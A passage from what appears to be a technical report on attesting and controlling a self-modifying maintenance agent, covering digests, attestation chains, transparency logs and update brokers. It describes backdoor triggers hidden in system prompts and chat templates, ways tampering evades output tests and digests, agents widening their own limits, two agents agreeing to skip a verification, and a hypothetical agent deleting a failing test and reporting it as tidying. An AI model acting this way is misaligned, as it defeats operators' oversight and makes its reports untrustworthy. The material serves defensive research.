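An operator could test the agent instead of checking digests, but testing catches a harmful change only if it shows up in the agent's work. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens.

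The study treated a deployed agent as six components: the model, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the document retrieval, the software libraries and a final step that processes the output. It tested a clean version and six tampered ones, each with one component changed, on 120 synthetic tasks per version. The tasks included answering factual questions, choosing tools and refusing to reveal secrets. Repeating this for three pairs of models and three random seeds gave 7,560 scored examples.

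Several evaluators then judged the outputs without seeing the components. Part of the scoring used fixed rules, and two language models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, acted as judges. Separately, the researchers compared the components' digests with a manifest.

| Method | Clean outputs accepted | Tampered outputs accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6% | 88.6% | 9.0 |
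| Strict rules | 85.4% | 73.1% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.7% | 94.1% | 5.6 |
| Comparing digests | 100% | 0% | 100 |

The title's claim about stronger judges is based on few evaluators, and Qwen3-8B barely differed from the standard rules. But the last column supports the broader point, because GPT-5-nano was worse than every other method at telling clean outputs from tampered ones. It judged quality, and many tampered versions still produced good answers. In one model pair, the substitute scored higher than the approved model, 100% against 92.8%.

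Asking the judge to look for tampering didn't help. When Su and colleagues had GPT-5-nano flag suspicious outputs, it flagged 54.0% of the clean ones and 52.6% of those with an altered prompt.

Output tests did catch changes that affected what they tested. The altered final step failed every task about keeping secrets. To study a change the tests would miss, Su and colleagues planted an instruction in the system prompt that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. On the ordinary tasks, Qwen2.5-7B made the same decisions as before. On 58 new tasks that contained the trigger, 81.0% of its outputs were harmful, compared with 13.3% for the clean version on ordinary tasks. The larger Qwen2.5-14B produced harmful outputs on all 58. Comparing digests caught the change without running any tasks, because the planted instruction had changed the prompt's bytes.

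They also prove a limit on output tests. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference between the clean and tampered versions' output distributions on the test inputs, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. For any test that uses $N$ random samples,

$$\bigl|P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{tampered}) - P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{clean})\bigr| \leq N\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, a hundred samples can raise the alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points, and if $\varepsilon$ is 0, no number of samples helps. A planted rule about the payments service would make $\varepsilon$ 0 in the maintenance agent if no test ticket mentioned that service.

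Digests caught all six tampered versions, but each version changed something on the manifest, so a mismatch was certain. When Su and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, a third of the outputs changed and every digest still matched. The digests also matched when the researchers hid the triggered instruction in the chat template, which arranges messages before the model receives them. Ordinary tasks showed no sign of that change, but 86.2% of outputs on triggered tasks were harmful.

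A reworded prompt and a minor library update both produced mismatches, although every decision stayed the same. The operator therefore has to review each mismatch, and a frequently updated library will produce many. The study used synthetic tasks and models of at most 20 billion parameters, but neither limit affects what a digest can detect, which depends on what the manifest covers. For the maintenance agent, the manifest should include sampling settings and environment variables as well as the obvious files. With a hosted model, the vendor controls the chat template, so the operator can't measure it.

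### Files that change after the check

Something may replace a file after the launcher checks it but before the harness uses it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. There is little research on it in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey of security work on coding agents, places only two papers in this category.

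*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presents 66 tasks in which an agent checks something, such as a file, and acts on it later. It tests rewriting the prompts, monitoring the checked items for changes, and fusing tools to shorten the time between check and use. Together these reduced the share of executed runs with such a gap from 12% to 8%. The modest improvement reflects how hard it is to control the order in which a model does things. Startup is easier because the launcher, an ordinary program, controls both the check and the loading.

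The remedy is to load the same bytes that passed the check. The launcher can read each file once, compute the digest from the copy in memory and give the harness that copy. Most harnesses have to open files themselves, so the launcher can instead copy the files into a new folder owned by another account, compute the digests from the copies and point the harness to that folder. Making the original files read-only isn't enough, because a program that opened one earlier may still be able to write to it. The lock described in NVIDIA's preview documentation replaces each protected file with a new copy, so programs that still have the old file open can't use it to change the new one.

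Code already in memory causes a related problem. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent updates a skill but the harness keeps a saved reference to the old code. One example was a real OpenClaw skill that packages files for publication. The old version included private version-control data in the package, and the updated version left it out. In 36 runs after an update, the records always listed the new version as selected, but the old code ran in 12 of them and caused harm in six.

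The old code ran in all 12 runs in which the harness reused its saved reference. It never ran in the other 24, where the harness looked up the current version or rechecked the reference at each call. A digest of the file on disk would have matched the new version in all 36 runs, so it would not have revealed the old code. The maintenance agent also publishes releases, so its harness should compare the digest of the code it is about to execute with the manifest every time.

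Rechecking also helps when someone replaces a skill's code after approval. In 231 paired runs across 77 skills and three models, Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the stored code added 161 harmful outcomes. Checking digests before use blocked the replacement code.

Settings can change mid-run too. Claude Code fetches server-managed settings every hour, and a skill may load long after startup. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, operators can change NemoClaw's network rules and model while the sandbox runs, but must recreate the sandbox to change the basic file restrictions. A newly approved network address stays approved across restarts of the same sandbox, so the original setup package no longer describes what the agent may do.

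The simplest remedy for a nightly agent is to turn off reloading, so changes take effect at the next run. If a restriction can't wait that long, the harness has to verify the new settings as the launcher would and log their digest with the time. The operator can then tell which rules applied to each tool call.

NemoClaw rechecks programs that use the network. It records a program's digest on first use and blocks its requests if the digest later changes. This catches a replacement made during the run, but not one made before the first use, because the altered program's digest then becomes the reference.

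### What a matching digest leaves out

The maintenance agent's memory file changes every night, so it can't have an approved digest. The launcher can still check that nothing altered the file between runs. When the backup job copies the file in the morning, it records the digest where the agent can't write, and the launcher compares the file's current digest with that record in the evening. This detects a daytime edit by another program, but not a false note that the agent saved during its own run, which is the more likely kind of attack.

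The measuring program itself is safe from the agent's edits if another account owns it, the kernel measures it and the agent has no administrator rights. Few researchers have extended the chain from hardware up to an agent. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a trial on one workstation in which all four test cases gave the intended results, but the TPM was simulated in software. A simulated TPM is no better protected than any other program, and the paper states that the trial does not demonstrate a genuine hardware root of trust. Showing the measurements to an outsider also requires a signature from the TPM, and the trial simulated that signature too.

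No measurement can detect that approved content is bad. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover from 77 faults. In 18 of them, an older skill version was still approved but had a defect. In another five, the digests matched but the harness used the wrong copy of the skill. An automatic repair that acted only on wrong digests therefore did nothing in these 23 cases. Across two models, the next task produced a useful result without the harm in 19 of 46 trials. Restoring the newest approved version of every skill raised that number to 32.

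That remedy works only after somebody has found the defect and approved a better version. If the operator signed a rules file that already contained the false waiver of the dependency check, the launcher would verify the file and load it every night.

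## Linking generations with a chain of attestations

A startup check compares tonight's files with the approved ones, but it doesn't show what happened on earlier nights. Suppose a misconfigured launcher let the maintenance agent start on Tuesday with a looser permission, and the agent restored the old settings on Thursday. Friday's digests would all match, although the agent had worked for two nights under a permission that nobody approved and may have saved notes as a result. To detect this, an operator or an outsider needs a tamper-evident record of every generation.

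### What each generation leaves behind

Each nightly run of the maintenance agent counts as one generation. Before the harness starts, a small program called the recorder, which runs under its own account, writes and signs a statement. The one for the third night might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "agent": "repo-maintenance",
  "generation": 3,
  "previous": "sha256:5be0...",
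  "frozen": "sha256:d930...",
  "memory": "sha256:46aa...",
  "changes": ["settings.json: curl moved from deny to allow"],
  "tests": {"suite": "sha256:e91c...", "passed": 412, "failed": 0},
  "approver": null,
  "time": "2026-12-03T21:00:00Z",
  "signatures": ["recorder: 9f3b..."]
}
```

The "frozen" field holds the digest of the manifest, which lists the frozen files. The "previous" field holds the digest of the entire preceding statement, including its signatures. If anyone edits statement 2, its digest no longer matches the "previous" field in statement 3. Hiding the edit would require rewriting and re-signing every later statement. Because the digest also covers the signatures, nobody can backdate an approval by adding it to an old statement.

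The statements should contain digests of notes and files, not their contents. An operator may have to delete a note that contains a customer's personal data, and deleting text from a statement would break every later link.

Software suppliers already keep records of this kind. With in-toto, a framework for securing the steps between source code and finished program, a project owner writes a "layout". According to CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment*, the layout defines the steps, who may carry out each one, and how files pass from one step to the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of it, and a user can compare the records with the layout. A layout for the maintenance agent could require the operator to approve rule changes, a build server to run the tests, and the tested files to have the same digests as the files the recorder measured. Without the last requirement, someone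 could test one version and install another.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that defines graded levels of protection for software builds. At build level 3, the platform that runs a build must generate or verify the fields in the build's record, with a few exceptions such as the digest of the output. The build steps must not have access to the signing key. In an agent's chain, the recorder corresponds to the platform and the agent to the build steps.

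SLSA's requirement that a build not influence the environment of the next build does not carry over to an iterating agent, which leaves notes to influence its next run. The chain can't rule out that influence, but it can record which memory file each generation started from.

### A break in the third generation

Suppose the maintenance agent has run for five nights. On the third, its settings allowed the download program curl, which the operator had prohibited. The launcher should have blocked that run, but someone had set it only to log mismatches.

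| Generation | Digest of this statement | Previous statement | Frozen files | Change | Signed by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a41c | None | 7c1e | First approved version | Recorder, operator | Accept |
| 2 | 5be0 | a41c | 7c1e | Two new notes | Recorder | Accept |
| 3 | 91f7 | 5be0 | d930 | curl allowed | Recorder | Reject |
| 4 | c26d | 91f7 | d930 | One new note | Recorder | Reject |
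| 5 | 08b3 | c26d | d930 | None | Recorder | Reject |

The verifier has the five statements and the public keys of the operator and the recorder. It accepts the first statement only if both have signed it. For each later statement $S_n$, let $p_n$ be the previous digest it names and $F_n$ the digest of its frozen files. Let $R_n$ and $O_n$ mean that the recorder's and the operator's signatures on it are valid. The verifier accepts generation $n$, written $V_n$, only if

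$$V_n = V_{n-1} \land \bigl(p_n = H(S_{n-1})\bigr) \land R_n \land \bigl(F_n = F_{n-1} \lor O_n\bigr).$$

Statement 3 names the right predecessor and has a valid signature from the recorder. But the frozen files have changed from 7c1e to d930 and the operator hasn't signed, so the last condition fails.

Generation 4 fails only because $V_3$ is false. Its files match its statement, its link to statement 3 is correct, and its frozen files haven't changed since the night before. Generation 5 fails in turn because $V_4$ is false. A verifier without the $V_{n-1}$ term would fail generation 3 but pass generations 4 and 5, although curl was allowed on all three nights.

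The agent could not have repaired the chain by restoring the old settings on the fourth night. That would have been another change to the frozen files without the operator's signature, and any notes from the third night would still be in memory. The operator has to find out what the agent did with curl, restore the settings and memory from generation 2, and sign a new starting statement. Similarly, under SLSA, an organisation that stops enforcing a control for a while has to count continuity afresh from a later version. The new starting statement should still name statement 5 as its predecessor, so that the lapse stays on record.

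### When the last statements are missing

Someone who wanted to hide the third night could give an outsider only statements 1 and 2. Both would pass, because a chain of digests shows whether anyone has altered or removed an earlier statement but not whether later ones exist.

A counter can reveal the gap if it only goes up and the agent can't reset it. A TPM, the protected component that stores the startup measurements, can hold the counter, and the recorder raises it by one for each statement. If the counter reads 5 and the chain ends at statement 2, three statements are missing, though the counter doesn't show what was in them.

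Another option is a transparency log, an append-only public list that somebody else runs. SLSA recommends publishing a digest of each attestation in a log outside the systems that hold the source and the packages. If the log has five entries for the maintenance agent, an outsider who receives only two statements knows to ask for the rest. The log also exposes a forked chain, in which two statements name statement 2 as their predecessor. It can't show a statement that the recorder never sent, so the launcher should wait for the log's receipt before starting the harness.

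The log's operator could still cheat by showing one version of the list to the outsider and another to everyone else, which engineers call a split view. Witnesses make this harder. IETF (2026), a draft specification for such logs, defines a witness as a party other than the log's operator that checks each new checkpoint, a signed summary of the log at a given size, against earlier ones. A witness adds its signature only after checking a proof that the log has grown without losing or changing earlier entries (transparency.dev, *can i get a witness network*).

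In a mailing-list discussion, the transparency-log project Sigsum (2022) points out that a witness's signature doesn't rule out a split view. It shows only that nobody has presented one to that witness, and a witness signing for the first time has no earlier checkpoint to compare against. Verifiers can therefore require signatures from several witnesses, as the specification *tlog cosignature* suggests.

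Suppose a verifier requires signatures from $q$ of $n$ witnesses, of whom $f$ are dishonest. An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting checkpoints, while a dishonest one may sign both. A split view therefore needs $(n - f) + 2f \geq 2q$, which means

$$f \geq 2q - n.$$

One dishonest witness is enough for a split view if the verifier requires three of five witnesses, but at least three have to be dishonest if it requires four.

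### Checking the machine behind the statements

Even a perfect chain is no use to an outsider if the agent is running on files other than the ones the chain covers. Remote attestation lets the outsider check. A verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the TPM signs it together with its current measurements. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the approved values. An old response fails because it contains a different nonce. IETF's *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026) specifies that the nonce must come from the verifier or from whoever relies on the result. If the agent chose the nonce, it could collect a signed response while its files were clean and present it later.

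A nonce shows when the TPM signed, but not when anyone took the measurements. IETF's *RFC 9334*, which sets out a general architecture for remote attestation, warns that the signed values may be much older than the signature. It gives a way to bound their age without synchronising clocks:

$$(t_{\text{checked}} - t_{\text{nonce}}) + (t_{\text{signed}} - t_{\text{measured}}) < \text{limit}$$

The verifier uses its own clock to time the first difference, between sending the nonce and receiving the answer. The device uses its clock to time the second, which is the age of the measurements when it answers. Suppose the launcher measures the maintenance agent's files at 21:00 and the verifier sends a nonce at 03:00. The answer arrives in four seconds, but the measurements are six hours old, so they fail a one-hour limit. The verifier must either trust the device to report the second difference honestly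 or have the launcher measure the files again.

The answer must also come from the right machine. An agent on an altered machine could forward the nonce to a clean one and return that machine's answer. Both machines have genuine TPMs, so a certificate from the TPM's manufacturer wouldn't reveal this, and the operator has to register the particular machine's key. *RFC 9334* also requires isolating whatever collects the measurements from whatever it measures, so that the measured program can't forge evidence about itself. The maintenance agent's harness must therefore not be able to run the recorder's signing program.

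Many outsiders can't judge raw measurements themselves, so they rely on a verifier. In the IETF's passport model, the verifier examines the machine's evidence and issues a signed result that the machine can show to others. In the background-check model, the outsider forwards the evidence to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport model saves time, but the machine may have changed since the verifier issued the result.

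Remote attestation can also cover an agent's tools. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, April 2026) proposes doing this with a secure enclave. An enclave is a part of a machine that the processor isolates from other software and measures as it starts. The harness would load a fixed set of tools before the session begins, and the enclave's first measurement would include them all. One signed report would then show that nobody had changed the tools since they were signed and that the session had no others.

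Kurtz and Krawiecka call this idea speculative and list what it can't guarantee. The measured tools may not suit the task, and their code may have had flaws when someone signed it. Tools that are harmless separately may also combine into something harmful, such as a way to send private data out. Measuring the environment doesn't establish what the agent will do. Measuring the code largely does so for a conventional program with a fixed course of execution, but a model chooses its steps as it goes. The maintenance agent's tools include a shell, so even a complete and correct list of tools would barely narrow down what the agent might run.

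### Certificates that stop working when the tools change

An agent's tools can also change during a run or between attestations. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, published in March 2026, ties access to the current set of tools through a capability-bound certificate. The certificate names the agent, its model, its public key and whoever issued it. It also contains a skills-manifest hash, a single digest computed from each tool's identifier, version, code digest and permissions. Let $H_v^{\text{cert}}$ be that digest for agent $v$ and $H_v(t)$ the digest of the tools it has at time $t$. The agent gets access only if

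$$H_v(t) = H_v^{\text{cert}}.$$

If the maintenance agent installed a web browser, the digest of its tools would change and its certificate would no longer grant access until a person or organisation issued a new one. The formal version of the rule denies access permanently after any mismatch, but the published procedure checks only the agent's current tools and a list of revoked certificates. An agent could therefore add a tool and remove it between two checks without losing access, unless somebody revoked its certificate. For closed-source tools, the digest covers only a public description, so a provider could change the code without changing the digest.

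The design leaves memory out of the digest because memory changes at every run, so a false note in memory never triggers the rule. The agent that Wang and colleagues tricked into issuing refunds used a tool it already had, so its certificate would have stayed valid.

When one agent certifies another, the new agent's access tier and rate limit can't exceed its parent's, its permitted models must be among its parent's, and it must be allowed to create strictly fewer further levels of agents. These limits suit a maintenance agent that hands part of a ticket to a helper, but not one that creates a successor every night. If each run certified the next and the first run had an allowance of three levels, the chain would end after three successors. The operator therefore has to issue each successor's certificate, or keep using the same certificate while the tools stay the same.

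These checks took little time in the evaluation. Verifying a chain of certificates took about 97 microseconds, and auditing 100,000 entries in the accompanying log took 3.46 seconds. The maintenance agent would need about 274 years to produce that many entries at one a night. In a pipeline of five agents that made real calls to Claude, the checks and logging added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute. The checks raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls, although the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate extended to 3.3%.

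The evidence on security is more limited. The system detected all seven attacks staged in the study's pipeline, but most of them broke an explicit rule in the certificate, such as by using an unlisted tool or model. Nine other attacks were automated tests of the code, which show that it rejects cases built to be rejected but don't establish that it withstands a determined attacker. When injected text spread from agent to agent, the system could trace it only afterwards.

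In the one attack of seven that got past the certificate, an agent with the right model and tools returned text that an attacker had supplied. A checker caught it by running the declared model again on the stored input and comparing the outputs. This check works well only if a model gives nearly the same answer each time. At the least random setting, repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 98.7% of characters on average, but those from Kimi K2.5 matched in 16.9%. The best cut-off for telling models apart was 14.6%, so an honest run of Kimi K2.5 could easily fall below it.

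### Evidence for one action at a time

An operator may care more about whether the agent should publish tonight's release than about its whole history. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (June 2026) proposed that outside services attest the facts behind each consequential action. The agent has no authority to carry out such an action itself. It declares what it wants to do, and a central hub issues a random identifier for the request. The agent then collects signed statements from the services that know the relevant facts.

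In a software deployment example, the build server, the code-review system and a security scanner each use their own key to sign their finding together with the identifier and an expiry time. The hub allows the deployment only if the tests passed, they cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers approved, and there are no unresolved comments or serious vulnerabilities. The identifier prevents the agent from reusing last month's security scan.

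This protects against false notes better than a chain does. If the maintenance agent's memory contained a false note that the maintainers had waived the dependency check, the agent might request a release without the check, but it couldn't produce the scanner's signature. But the method covers only actions that the operator has designated. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a service's signed finding can be false, that facts can change before the expiry time, and that an agent could pursue a harmful aim through steps that each have proper evidence. The implementation is a proof of concept without measurements.

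If the agent can edit the tests, it can delete a failing one, and the build server will then correctly attest that all tests passed. The server's attestation should therefore include the digest of the test suite, which the hub can compare with the digest of the frozen suite.

The two methods also work together. The hub issues a signed receipt for each completed action, and a later action can require that receipt. An operator could treat a change to the frozen files as one of these actions and add its receipt to the chain as evidence of approval.

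### Which fields must come from someone else

Suppose the maintenance agent deletes an acceptance test that keeps failing. It describes the change as "tidied up the tests", runs the remaining ones, reports that they all passed, and appends this to a log in its own folder. Every digest matches and every signature is valid. The chain accurately records what the agent reported, but the cryptography doesn't verify that the report is true.

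| Field | What the agent could do if it supplied the field | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous statement | Leave out a generation | Recorder, with a copy in an outside log |
| Digests of files | Report approved values for altered files | Recorder, with the TPM's signature for an outsider |
| List of changes | Describe a loosened check as tidying | A program that compares the two versions |
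| Test evidence | Remove tests or report invented results | A build server with its own copy of the frozen tests |
| Approver | Approve its own change | Operator, with a key the agent can't use |
| Time and nonce | Backdate a statement or reuse an old answer | The outside log and the verifier |

The agent can still explain why it made a change, since it may be the only source for that. The explanation belongs in a separate field with the agent's own signature, and the verifier shouldn't use it to accept or reject anything.

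The agent also shouldn't decide whether a check takes place. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by other researchers in which two agents were instructed to verify each other's identity but agreed to skip one of the two checks. They conclude that a conventional program outside the model has to enforce such steps.

SLSA's strictest source level requires two trusted people to approve every change and review its final form. Only humans count as trusted people, so a change that an agent wrote needs two human reviewers. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot", but only if nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or code. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions is a poor candidate for that exemption.

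Evidence of how an agent behaves during a run can come from outside the agent too. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers. A collector on each machine observes the agent's requests to the operating system and signs reports about them, and a central verifier compares the reports with limits set for the task. The verifier also sends random challenges so that a collector can't delay reporting a violation. AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in its tests, but the limits alone caught only 75%, and detecting the rest required matching against known attack patterns. The system assumes that the attacker has no administrator rights, because an attacker who had them could tamper with the collector.

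Adding witnesses helps only if they don't all rely on the same source. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of missing a bad change, independently of the others. All three miss it in 0.1% of cases. If they all read the same summary, and there is a probability $c$ that it hides the change, the chance that all three miss it becomes

$$c + (1 - c)(0.1)^3.$$

With $c = 5\%$, this is about 5.1%, roughly fifty times as high. Having the reviewers read the actual differences between the files removes the shared summary and costs less than hiring a fourth reviewer.

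Even if the agent can't reach the recorder, the build server or the approval key, the company controls them and could use them to sign a false history. SLSA explicitly doesn't address organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. An outside log would stop the company from replacing the history later, but not from recording a false one in the first place. Outsiders who need more assurance have to obtain some of the evidence directly, for example by sending the machine a nonce they chose or by running the acceptance tests on files whose digests match those in the chain.

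## Deciding which of the agent's own changes to accept

The attestation chain rejects any frozen-file change that the operator hasn't signed, but it doesn't help the operator decide what to sign. The operator has to sign some changes because the code that the files describe keeps changing, so a frozen file can become wrong without anyone editing it.

### Rules that go out of date

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do with an outdated instruction file. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, a file might tell the agent to report progress with the print command after the whole project had moved to a logging library. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project, and each feature involved four or five choices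 between the two conventions. Half of the 320 runs had an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow the code instead. In the runs without that sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the outdated file (86.4% for Claude Code and 93.9% for Codex).

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs without the sentence, but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

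Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness delivering the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Vendors train models to rank tool output below instructions so that planted text can't redirect them. The extra sentence told agents to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement. It raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and stopped the rewrites.

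That sentence suits conventions but would be dangerous for rules. The maintenance agent writes code, so if code outranked every written rule, the agent could relax a rule by writing code that broke it. Xu and Wu distinguish a rule, such as running the tests before a commit, from a description of the code, which anyone can check against the code. An operator who already keeps rules and conventions in separate files can apply the sentence only to the conventions.

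Outdated paths and commands cause less visible trouble. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated instructions from real repositories and had two Claude models fix bugs with each instruction left unchanged, corrected or removed. One instruction was a test command for a folder that had since moved. When it was left unchanged, agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check of the bug fix ran no tests, but the harness reported the command as successful. The agents recovered and fixed nearly every bug, so task success rates would not have shown the problem.

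Across the study, 133 runs used an outdated path from the instruction file, and only 21 of the final replies mentioned the mismatch. No agent suggested a correction in its reply, and none edited the file in any of the 732 runs. The agents were prompted only to fix a bug, so they might well have proposed corrections if asked. An operator who wants such proposals should ask for them in the agent's instructions.

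### How an update broker works

The maintenance agent needs a way to correct its files without being able to write to them. The update broker that Chen and colleagues suggested could make the changes for it, as follows:

1. During its run, the agent saves a proposal in a folder set aside for this. The proposal contains the new version of the file, the digest of the version it started from and a reason.
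2. After the agent exits, the broker starts under its own account. It rejects the proposal if the starting digest doesn't match the current file, since the change could otherwise undo a newer one.
3. The broker compares the two versions itself and ignores the agent's description of the change.
4. It classifies the change as tightening, neutral or widening.
5. It applies the approval rule for that class. Tightening and neutral changes can go through automatically, while a widening waits for the operator's signature.
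6. It writes the accepted file, issues a manifest with a higher version number and sends the outcome to the recorder. The change takes effect at the next startup.

Automatic approval requires an adjustment to the chain. The operator can give the broker its own key and have verifiers accept that key only for changes that don't widen anything. Let $B_n$ mean that the broker's signature on generation $n$ is valid and $T_n$ that the verifier's own comparison finds no widening. The last condition in the chain's test then becomes

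$$F_n = F_{n-1} \lor O_n \lor (B_n \land T_n).$$

A stolen broker key would then not be enough to widen the agent's authority, but the verifier would need the settings as well as their digests.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a working broker of this kind for an agent that proposes changes to its own policy. Proposals can contain only policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category, so the agent cannot propose changes to the program that judges it. Each proposal must also predict its effect on a set of recorded cases. The broker replays those cases and closes the proposal if the prediction was wrong, because a proposer that misjudges its own change may not understand it. In a demonstration, the agent proposed lowering its risk threshold for notifying a person from 0.80 to 0.59, and the broker applied this tightening automatically. Soni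 notes that all the evidence comes from the project's own tests.

### Telling tightening from widening

A change to the settings is a tightening if some request gets a stricter outcome, such as ask instead of allow, and none gets a looser one. It is neutral if every outcome stays the same. Any other change is a widening, including one that removes some permissions and adds others.

Software can check this reliably for some policy languages. Cedar Analysis, a tool from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, mathematically proves whether a new policy is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, meaning that each version allows something the other doesn't. AWS has offered a related check for its customers' access policies since 2023. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023), security teams can automatically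 approve changes that meet their standards and inspect the rest more closely.

| Change the maintenance agent proposes | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move force-pushes from ask to deny | One stricter outcome | Tightening, applied automatically |
| Delete a duplicate deny rule | Nothing | Neutral, applied automatically |
| Allow package installation without asking | One looser outcome | Widening, needs a signature |
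| Replace permission to run tests in the old folder with permission for the new one | One stricter, one looser | Incomparable, needs a signature |
| Correct the test folder in the conventions file | Only text | A person reviews it |

The last two rows could both result from moving one test folder. A correction that looks routine can grant a new permission, so the broker should not approve it just because the agent describes it as "updated path".

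Text is harder to classify because no program can reliably work out everything a sentence permits. Even structured settings can be ambiguous. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, requires the owner to confirm by fingerprint or face recognition when a change clears the list of approved addresses. Some programs treat an empty list as no restriction, so deleting every entry can loosen the rules even though it appears to tighten them.

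Tightening the agent's permissions can also do harm. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires two signatures before a permissive change takes effect, but lets either of two officials apply a restriction immediately, on the grounds that refusing by default creates no new security risk. This isn't true if a safeguard depends on the permission. If the maintenance agent denied itself the security scanner, it might publish unscanned releases. The broker should therefore not automatically accept restrictions on checks, logs or alerts. If it automatically accepts all other restrictions while every widening waits for a person, restrictions can accumulate until the agent can't do its job. The operator therefore has to review them from time to time.

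The same model handles rollback by publishing the old policy under a new version number. This also satisfies the launcher's check against rollback attacks.

An operator could instead tell the agent not to widen its own limits. Hossain and Mahmud (2026) tested this in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, using an agent with a tool for editing its own configuration. They sent it ordinary requests and monitored six protected settings, such as where the agent could write and who could contact it. With no protection, GPT-5.6 Luna saved a protected value on 25 of 72 requests. For instance, when asked to make its interface reachable from a laptop on the same wifi, it usually opened the interface to the local network.

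A prompt that named the six settings stopped every request that used those names, but it did not reduce how often requests that described only a goal led to a wider limit (10 of 36, compared with 8 of 36 without the prompt). A prompt that described the forbidden effects had the opposite result. A check inside the configuration tool let no protected value through in 167 cases across two models, including 65 in which the model tried to set one. For five of the six settings, the check refused every new value because it couldn't always distinguish a narrower value from a wider one.

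The check covered only that tool, and Hossain and Mahmud warn that an agent with a shell could edit the file directly. The write barriers are therefore still needed alongside a broker. The broker should also log the proposals it rejects, because accepted changes alone don't show whether an agent has repeatedly tried to widen its limits.

### Comparing versions of a skill

A skill combines instructions, code and tool declarations, so it is harder to compare than a settings file. Digests show which parts changed, but not whether an unfamiliar skill is a rewritten version of an approved one.

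Liu, Wu and Li (2026), in *Per-Component Skill Identity*, developed a fingerprint for this. An encoder, a model that turns text into numbers, converts each part into a list of 768 numbers, so that parts with similar content get similar lists. The method then reduces each list to 320 bits. If $d$ of those bits differ between two versions of a part, their similarity is

$$1 - \frac{d}{320}.$$

The three fingerprints total at most 120 bytes. Keeping them separate shows which part changed, for instance the code but not the instructions.

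Liu and colleagues tested the fingerprint on 360 skills that attack programs had made by tampering with clean ones. It matched 335 of them (93%) to a harmless skill on record with an overall similarity of at least 0.85. It matched only 3 of 44 malicious skills found in the wild, most of which had no harmless original to match. A broker could therefore use fingerprints to find the approved version of a skill that the agent had renamed or rewritten, but it could conclude little from a missing match.

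A close match doesn't make a skill safe either. Among 262 tampered skills paired with their clean originals, 252 had altered instructions, and every altered set scored above 0.85 for similarity. In one group, the alteration was the line telling the agent to run the harmful script, so a reviewer who skipped instructions that had barely changed would have missed it. Liu and colleagues recommend using the fingerprint only to find the version to compare against. Exact digests then show which parts need checking, and the reviewer also has to consider how an altered part works with the unaltered ones.

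Metere adds a rule that an agent may not edit a skill it has loaded unless someone approves the edit. The log records the skill's digests before and after the edit, and someone has to verify the new version before the next session can load it.

### Fixing authority while the agent learns

The broker controls changes to files, but the agent also changes through its memory and experience. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent can learn anything without gaining authority.

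The system starts with a frozen commitment $S$, which states the agent's task, the effects it must not cause and the upper limit on its authority. The system hashes $S$ to a digest and recomputes the digest at every startup. $S$ excludes memory, skills, weights and tool versions, so these can change without affecting the digest.

Every action then has to pass a gate that judges it by its effect instead of its name. The possible effects include changing source code, changing a test, reading a secret, altering a log and changing the policy. A verifier estimates which of these a proposed program $\pi$ would have in situation $\sigma$. Let $A(\pi, \sigma)$ be that estimate and $\ell_S$ the ceiling. The gate $G_S$ follows the rule

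$$G_S(\pi, \sigma) = \text{allow} \iff A(\pi, \sigma) \sqsubseteq \ell_S,$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means that the estimate contains no effect beyond the ceiling. If the maintenance agent labelled an edit "update value" but the edit changed an acceptance test, the gate would treat it as a change to a test and refuse it.

The guarantee rests on one assumption about write access. The learned parts of the agent can influence which actions it proposes, but they can't write to the commitment, the ceiling, the store of signatures or the gate's code. Under that assumption, Qin and colleagues prove that over a run of $n$ checks

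$$P(\text{some executed action exceeds the ceiling}) \leq \delta_A(n) + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \delta_{\text{hash}}.$$

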